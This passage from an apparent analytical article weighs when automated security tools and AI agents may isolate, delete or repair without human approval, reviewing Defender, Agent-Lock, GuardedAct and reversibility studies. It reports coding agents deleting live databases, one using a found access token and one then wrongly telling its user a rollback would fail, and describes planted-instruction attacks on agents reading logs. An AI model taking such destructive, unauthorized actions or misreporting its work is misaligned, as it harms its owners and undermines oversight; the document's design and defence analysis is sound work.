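which means fewer than 900 laptops. If a real outbreak would cost $2 million, the limit rises to 9,000. In practice it may be lower, because costs can grow faster than the number of machines. A shop that loses one of its ten checkouts has longer lines, and a shop that loses all ten has to close.

If an agent must ask before isolating more than 100 laptops, it can do at most $200,000 of harm by mistake in this example. But when ransomware spreads fast, a company needs to isolate laptops beyond the cap too, and an attacker who knew about the cap could use it up with decoys. A better design might switch to a milder action above the cap, such as blocking file sharing between the remaining laptops, which would hinder ransomware but let people keep using email.

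This risk remains when a person makes the decision. In Iowa in 2010, IT staff mistook a McAfee false alarm for a worm and shut down the whole city and county network.

### Machines that cannot safely lose their connection

If an agent isolates a hospital's medication system, an administrator can reconnect it in minutes, but a patient may already have received the wrong dose. Isolating a server that controls pumps or a furnace may leave the equipment running without instructions. Isolating such machines is reversible only if the connection returns before anyone is hurt, which an agent cannot count on.

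*C* is much higher for these machines. If wrongly isolating a control server costs $3 million and the agent is 90 percent certain, the expected cost of isolating it is $300,000, compared with $180,000 for waiting. The agent should therefore ask before isolating the server, though it should isolate a laptop immediately on the same evidence. When lives are at risk, a company also has to decide how much harm it will accept, which it can't do by comparing dollar amounts.

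Trend Micro, another security vendor, recommends excluding critical computers from certain response actions. By Microsoft's count, however, attackers compromise a high-value machine such as a domain controller in more than 78 percent of human-operated attacks. Exempting these machines from all automated responses would keep the security software from disrupting the business but leave attackers' preferred targets exposed.

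Defender automatically isolates only workstations. On critical servers it takes a narrower action, blocking particular ports and directions of traffic depending on the server's role, according to trackr.live. A domain controller could in principle keep processing logins while refusing the connections that an intruder needs. Fenigshtein adds that these servers have less routine activity than ordinary computers, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. This higher *p* partly offsets the servers' higher *C*.

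The distinction between servers and workstations is crude, however. The computer at a nurses' station or the one used to monitor a water plant may be an ordinary Windows workstation. Defender allows exceptions during isolation, so a hospital could keep the link to its records system open, but an intruder on that computer could use the same link.

Preparation can reduce the disruption from isolating a machine more than any setting can. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. If the utility has already practiced running its pumps by hand, disconnecting the control server is much less disruptive. This is a good reason for CISA to ask for containment actions that organizations have tested as well as approved.

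### False alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker who cannot break into an important system might still get its automated defenses to shut it off. Someone who has stolen an account's password could run well-known attack tools under that account to make Defender disable it. This does the attacker little good if the account belongs to an ordinary employee, but it could delay the company's whole response if it belongs to the administrator who would have to release other machines.

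Blocking an internet address carries a similar risk because several devices can share it. If one device behind an office router is infected, Defender could block the router's address, which would also block everyone else who uses it.

These provoked alarms need not count against a detector's precision, because there is an attacker, but the response to them can still do harm. The formula handles them badly because it treats *C* as the cost of an accident, whereas an attacker would choose the account or moment that makes *C* highest. A company can keep one emergency administrator account exempt so that somebody can always undo a mistake. It must then guard that account especially well, because Defender will not contain anyone who steals it.

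### An isolated intruder is still inside

Isolation leaves the attacker's code on the machine, and the attacker keeps any stolen passwords. About half an hour into one attack that Microsoft describes, the attackers used a compromised account to try to encrypt computers over the network. Defender had already contained the account, so the attempt failed on the computers it protected. Later that day the attackers tried again with other accounts, which Defender also had to contain.

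The time limit on isolation is a useful safeguard when a clean laptop is isolated by mistake, because it restores the connection even if nobody notices. But if the laptop is infected and nobody has cleaned it, the time limit reconnects the intruder. A company with no staff on duty at weekends would therefore want an isolation that starts on Friday night to last at least until Monday morning. Isolation disrupts little work over a weekend, except on machines that people need then.

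## AI agents that need approval for actions they cannot undo

Microsoft chose in advance the few actions that Defender may take on its own during an attack. An agent built on a language model can plan its own steps using whatever tools its owner connects, including tools that delete things. Several designs from 2026 let such an agent take some actions alone but require a person's approval for riskier ones. Their developers disagree about which actions are reversible, and the published tests suggest that people would have to answer a great many approval requests.

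### Two databases deleted by coding agents

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was testing the agent during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

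In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab writes on the blog of the hosting company Railway that the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the database.

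Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, but a deletion sent through its programming interface took effect at once. Before Railway removed this difference, an employee explained it to a customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Railway recovered PocketOS's data anyway. The 48-hour period now covers both routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

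Deleting a volume could be undone if a person did it through the website but not if an agent did it by sending commands, so a list that marked the action as reversible would have been wrong for the agent. Whoever classifies an agent's actions has to check which route the agent will use.

### A security agent that removed trusted certificates

Defender had a comparable fault in 2026. DigiCert, a company that issues certificates used to verify websites and software, had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, and Microsoft added a detection rule to protect customers. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that an update on 30 April made Defender flag genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. On some machines, Defender removed them from the store of certificates that Windows trusts. Notebookcheck adds that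 the rule matched the hashes of two root certificates found on almost every Windows machine.

Microsoft corrected the Defender rule that had flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware. DigiCert's Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told customers that Defender should restore the certificates automatically once it had updated, a repair McAfee's customers did not have in 2010. Defender's action was reversible, but some organizations had already mistaken the alerts for a real infection and taken the destructive step of rebuilding entire systems. An approval gate might not have prevented the rebuilds, because the people who would have answered the requests believed the alerts.

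A detection rule caused this error, not a language model's judgment. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a security agent run by a language model destroyed its owner's data. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because companies may rarely let them delete anything without human approval, and a company that lost data this way would have little reason to announce it.

### Three ways to limit an agent

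*SENTINEL-RL*, a September 2026 design from Indiana University, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent runs read-only queries freely. It takes reversible containment actions, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second language model has checked the reasoning. It takes irreversible actions only after a person clicks a button to approve them. The agent first tests containment actions on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only server that looks up internet addresses. Staff can run the reversal script for any action with one click.

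*SENTINEL-RL* puts disconnecting a computer in the irreversible tier, although an administrator can usually reconnect it in minutes. It also describes human approval as necessary for any change to infrastructure, which would leave few actions in the middle tier that the agent could take without approval. A company that adopted the design would first have to decide which actions need approval.

The trained part of the system can choose only among four kinds of query and a final verdict, so the tests measured how well it recognizes attacks and do not help here. On eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91 percent of the events it flagged were real attacks, and it found 87 percent of the attacks. The median time to display a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, including 3.8 seconds to write an explanation. This excludes the time the analyst took to decide. The reported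 tests did not run any reversal scripts.

Agent-Lock, a program presented in February 2026, sits between an AI agent and the tools it controls. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, treats the agent as an untrusted operator whose every request needs checking (a SOC is a security operations center). The procedure is as follows:

1. Agent-Lock removes text that looks like instructions from log entries that an attacker could have written.
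2. The agent fills in a form with the action, the target, the evidence and a rollback plan.
3. Agent-Lock looks up the target in the organization's records. They show how critical the machine is, what role an account has, and whether somebody has approved maintenance at that time.
4. It compares the request with the agent's recent actions. More than three medium-risk actions within a minute, for example, go to a person.
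5. It allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

Agent-Lock's decision to block an action depends more on the importance of the target than on whether the action can be undone. It always blocks the agent from isolating or shutting down the most critical machines, such as domain controllers, even though staff can reverse an isolation. It also treats any machine missing from the records as critical. When Agent-Lock blocks a request, it returns an error to the agent and logs the request, but does not alert anyone. If an intruder controls a domain controller, Agent-Lock should refer the request to a person for approval instead of refusing it.

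Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, with GPT-4 as the agent. Without Agent-Lock, the agent took a harmful or incorrect action in 14 percent of runs on harmless anomalies and in 22 percent of runs where the logs contained planted instructions or falsely implicated internal machines. Agent-Lock reduced both figures to zero, but correct responses to real threats fell from 98 to 94 percent. When Addington switched off the check on where the evidence came from, eight of ten planted instructions succeeded, although the agent had filled in the form correctly each time.

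The last result is the most informative because it shows which check was effective. The zeros are less impressive because they cover only 30 incidents. Even if those were a random sample of real incidents, finding no errors would only rule out an error rate above about 10 percent. The experiments also left out the limits on sequences of actions. Addington proves that the agent cannot disrupt a critical machine, but the proof assumes that the records label every such machine correctly.

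Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a table that a company's security leaders fill in, with one row for each job an agent does. Each type of action (reading, writing, sending, spending or deleting) gets its own level of autonomy. The five levels range from a person doing all the work to the agent acting alone and a person auditing it later. An agent that cleans up phishing email might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each deletion.

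According to SANS, an agent earns autonomy through its record and keeps it only until a set date, and the decision is reconsidered if the model changes significantly. Reconsidering after a model change suits language models well, because vendors replace them every few months and one version's good record may not predict how the next will perform.

Zeltser counts isolating a machine as writing because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process counts as deleting. Quarantining a file does too, because recovery depends on a saved copy that the product may later discard. An organization that keeps those copies can still let the agent quarantine files without approval. The matrix only records decisions, so the organization also needs tools that can enforce them by holding one kind of action for approval while allowing another.

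### GuardedAct's score for reversibility and blast radius

GuardedAct combines reversibility and blast radius in a single number. It repairs faults in cloud services and does not defend against attackers, but a security agent could use the same calculation. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, have a language model propose several repairs for each fault. A simulator tries each repair on a replica of the services, and GuardedAct then calculates its "rollback confidence":

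RC = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B* is the blast radius. For each service within three links of the target, GuardedAct multiplies the service's traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the fraction of the simulation in which the service runs badly, then adds up the results. *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the same incident. *r* is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily staff can undo that type of repair. GuardedAct carries out a repair alone if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person.

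With that threshold, GuardedAct acts alone as long as *B* / *B*max is no more than 0.4 / (1 − *r*):

| Repair | *r* | Largest share of *B*max at which GuardedAct acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain a service (move work off it) | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% |
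| An action nobody can undo | 0 | 40% |

The last row shows what would happen if someone added deletion to the five repairs above it, which are the only ones GuardedAct can choose. An action with *r* = 0 and a tenth of the maximum blast radius scores 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, the same as an action with *r* = 0.9 and the full blast radius (1 − 1 × 0.1). GuardedAct would carry out both without asking for approval.

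*B* counts only slow responses and errors during one simulated minute. Deleting a company's backups would slow nothing down, so *B* would be zero and the deletion would get a perfect score of 1. Giving the two actions the same score could be reasonable if *B* measured all the harm and *r* were the probability that an undo succeeds, because *B* × (1 − *r*) would then be the expected lasting damage.

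Another problem is that each repair is measured against the others in the same incident, so its score can change even when its risk does not. Suppose the language model proposes a restart with a *B* of 0.5 and another repair with a *B* of 1. The restart scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person has to approve it. If the model also proposes a third repair with a *B* of 2, the restart scores 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775 and goes ahead without approval. If the restart is the only proposal, any effect, however small, gives it a score of 0.1.

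GuardedAct would avoid most of these problems if it used a fixed *B*max based on past incidents and sent any action with a very low *r* to a person, regardless of its blast radius.

Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials on a demonstration social network, with five kinds of fault:

| Result | Language model acts freely | Fixed rules | Model limited to the five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
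| Faults repaired within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollbacks that worked when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

Limiting the model to five repairs achieved more than half of the reduction in harm, without simulation or human review. A company could apply this simple measure to almost any agent. Even with GuardedAct, one rollback in ten failed, so having an undo does not guarantee that an action is harmless.

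The average recovery time of 61.4 seconds appears to exclude the time people spend reviewing 35 percent of the actions. The limited model takes 52.6 seconds, and the simulation adds 8.2 seconds per action, for a total of 60.8. That leaves 0.6 seconds for human review.

A stricter threshold reduces harm but needs far more human attention. As Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12 percent to below 2 percent, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5 to 80 percent and recovery fell from 94 to 65 percent.

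### Sorting 536 tools into five classes

The three conditions for a true undo come from a November 2026 study in which Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | 333 |
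| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable substitute at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

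Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 31 (15 percent) are restorable and 115 (57 percent) are irreversible. The collection includes tools for payments, code and web browsing, so the shares may differ for security tools. An agent using this collection could not do much if it were limited to restorable changes.

The labels are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75, or 50.7 percent, matched the original labels. Another 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools originally labeled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change before someone reversed it. The match rate therefore reflects unclear boundaries between the classes more than the number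 of wrong labels.

To see how the classes would work as an approval gate, the researchers counted the points in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, where different rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. An attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in harmless runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
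|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything except reading | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to reversibility class and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

Sorting actions by reversibility produced nine more approval requests than asking before any change. It averaged about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

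The rule caught the 11 additional attack actions only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure if the agent has already read private data. An agent can leak such data through the web address it requests. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The 29 cases come from a set of 47 successful attacks. The researchers left out the other 18 attacks because they could not tie them to a particular action.

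### When undoing the agent's work erases someone else's

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an edit preserves later work. An agent edited a file, a later edit changed a different paragraph, and the researchers reversed the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it in all four. If both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

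A similar loss occurred in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added an entry to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that entry. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported success.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, the agent has to write a reversal script when it proposes an action. By the time staff run the script, a colleague may have changed the same firewall or account settings. The script should therefore first compare the current settings with those the agent left, and stop if they differ.

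### Approval fatigue

A person who receives many approval requests may start to approve them without much thought. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and makes 1.6 requests per task, as in the replay. Reviewing each request for 30 seconds would take more than 13 hours a day, and 30 seconds is too short to examine the evidence for deleting a server.

Sufi's review of the tools is a small example of how this can go wrong. An AI system proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal wrongly classed a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool could write a file.

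One option is for agents to ask for approval less often. Agent-Lock treats interruptions as a drawback and does not alert anyone about low-risk actions that have trustworthy evidence and stay within preset limits. Making more actions reversible, as Zeltser advises, would also reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a version of this in which the agent saves a copy before adding to a private file. It eliminated only one of the 1,904 requests, but few of the recorded actions qualified. An agent that mostly quarantines files would benefit much more.

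A company can also approve a type of action once, within limits, such as isolating up to five workstations when the evidence is strong. It can measure staff fatigue on the remaining requests by inserting a few that it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff approve.

### Delay

An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, calls a 20-minute wait for approval "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker. If intruders take an average of 29 minutes to spread, as CrowdStrike reports, about half would spread during that wait, according to the same rough model used for Defender.

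The article's examples are isolating a compromised server and revoking an access token. Staff can reconnect the server and issue a new token, so a company that requires approval only for irreversible actions could let the agent do both immediately. The objection is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, and against counting the disconnection of a computer as irreversible, as *SENTINEL-RL* does. It is a much weaker argument against requiring approval before the agent wipes a server it has already isolated.

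### Wrong labels

Rules based on reversibility fail if actions are labeled wrongly, and the designs label even isolation, one of the most common responses to an attack, differently. *SENTINEL-RL* treats it as irreversible and Zeltser treats it as recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would presumably class it as hard to recover, because that class includes changes to availability. Each label suits some machines, since reconnecting a laptop fixes the problem but reconnecting a hospital's medication system may come too late.

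Tool makers' labels are not enough to determine which actions need approval. MCP lets a maker label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own for 481 tools, and the two sets put 118 of the tools in different classes. In 20 cases, an agent relying on the maker's labels would have acted alone where the researchers' labels required approval. Nobody has established which labels are correct.

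The agent should not decide either. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work. An agent that wrongly expects a rollback to succeed could do permanent damage. Agent-Lock requires the agent to supply a rollback plan, but its published sample rules do not check whether the plan would work.

A safer default is to treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do. A company can then relabel the tool as reversible after testing the undo on a spare system. The test should use the same interface and permissions as the agent, and someone else should make a change between the action and the undo. Such a test would have exposed the difference between Railway's two ways of deleting a volume.

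### The argument for wider autonomy

Some people in the industry think these restrictions will make defenders lose to attackers. Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, calls for taking AI "off the leash". In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), he argues that autonomous AI lets defenders detect and fix threats at machine speed. In a column for SC Media, he adds that attackers wear analysts down with endless alerts, and he wants defenders to remediate "without a human in the loop".

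Aubley's company has an interest in this conclusion, but both points deserve an answer. Speed is a strong reason to let an agent contain an attack without approval. But remediation also includes deleting files and rebuilding machines, which are rarely urgent once the agent has stopped the attack from spreading. The point about exhausted analysts applies to these actions too, because a tired person may add little to a decision about deletion. That is a reason to send analysts fewer requests, but it supports full autonomy only if the agent makes fewer serious mistakes than they do. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of agents' and analysts' mistakes in destructive actions on working networks.

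Others argue for autonomy in narrower cases. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* would allow it only for decisions where the speed difference between attack and defense determines the outcome. A SecurityWeek column would make human approval the default but allow automated containment in the first seconds of an attack, with people taking over when the agent's confidence drops or the stakes get too high. Both positions fit well with letting an agent isolate a laptop without approval but requiring it to ask before wiping one.

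The best operational evidence for wider autonomy comes from *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network. The agents resolved more than 90 percent of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They acted unnecessarily in less than 5 percent of cases, and none of those mistakes affected customers. Malik works for Microsoft and does not say how many incidents the percentages are based on.

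These agents have a great deal of freedom within firm limits. The system allows only reversible actions, saves each device's configuration before changing it, and caps the number of devices an action can affect. If one type of repair fails too often, the agents automatically lose some authority over it. The results therefore support autonomy for reversible actions and leave destructive ones untested. They also come from network faults, which do not try to deceive the agent as an intruder might.

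A few destructive actions should not wait for approval, such as killing ransomware that keeps encrypting files on an isolated laptop. A company could let its agent kill any process that is encrypting files in bulk on an ordinary workstation, but require approval before the agent deletes a file or wipes a disk.
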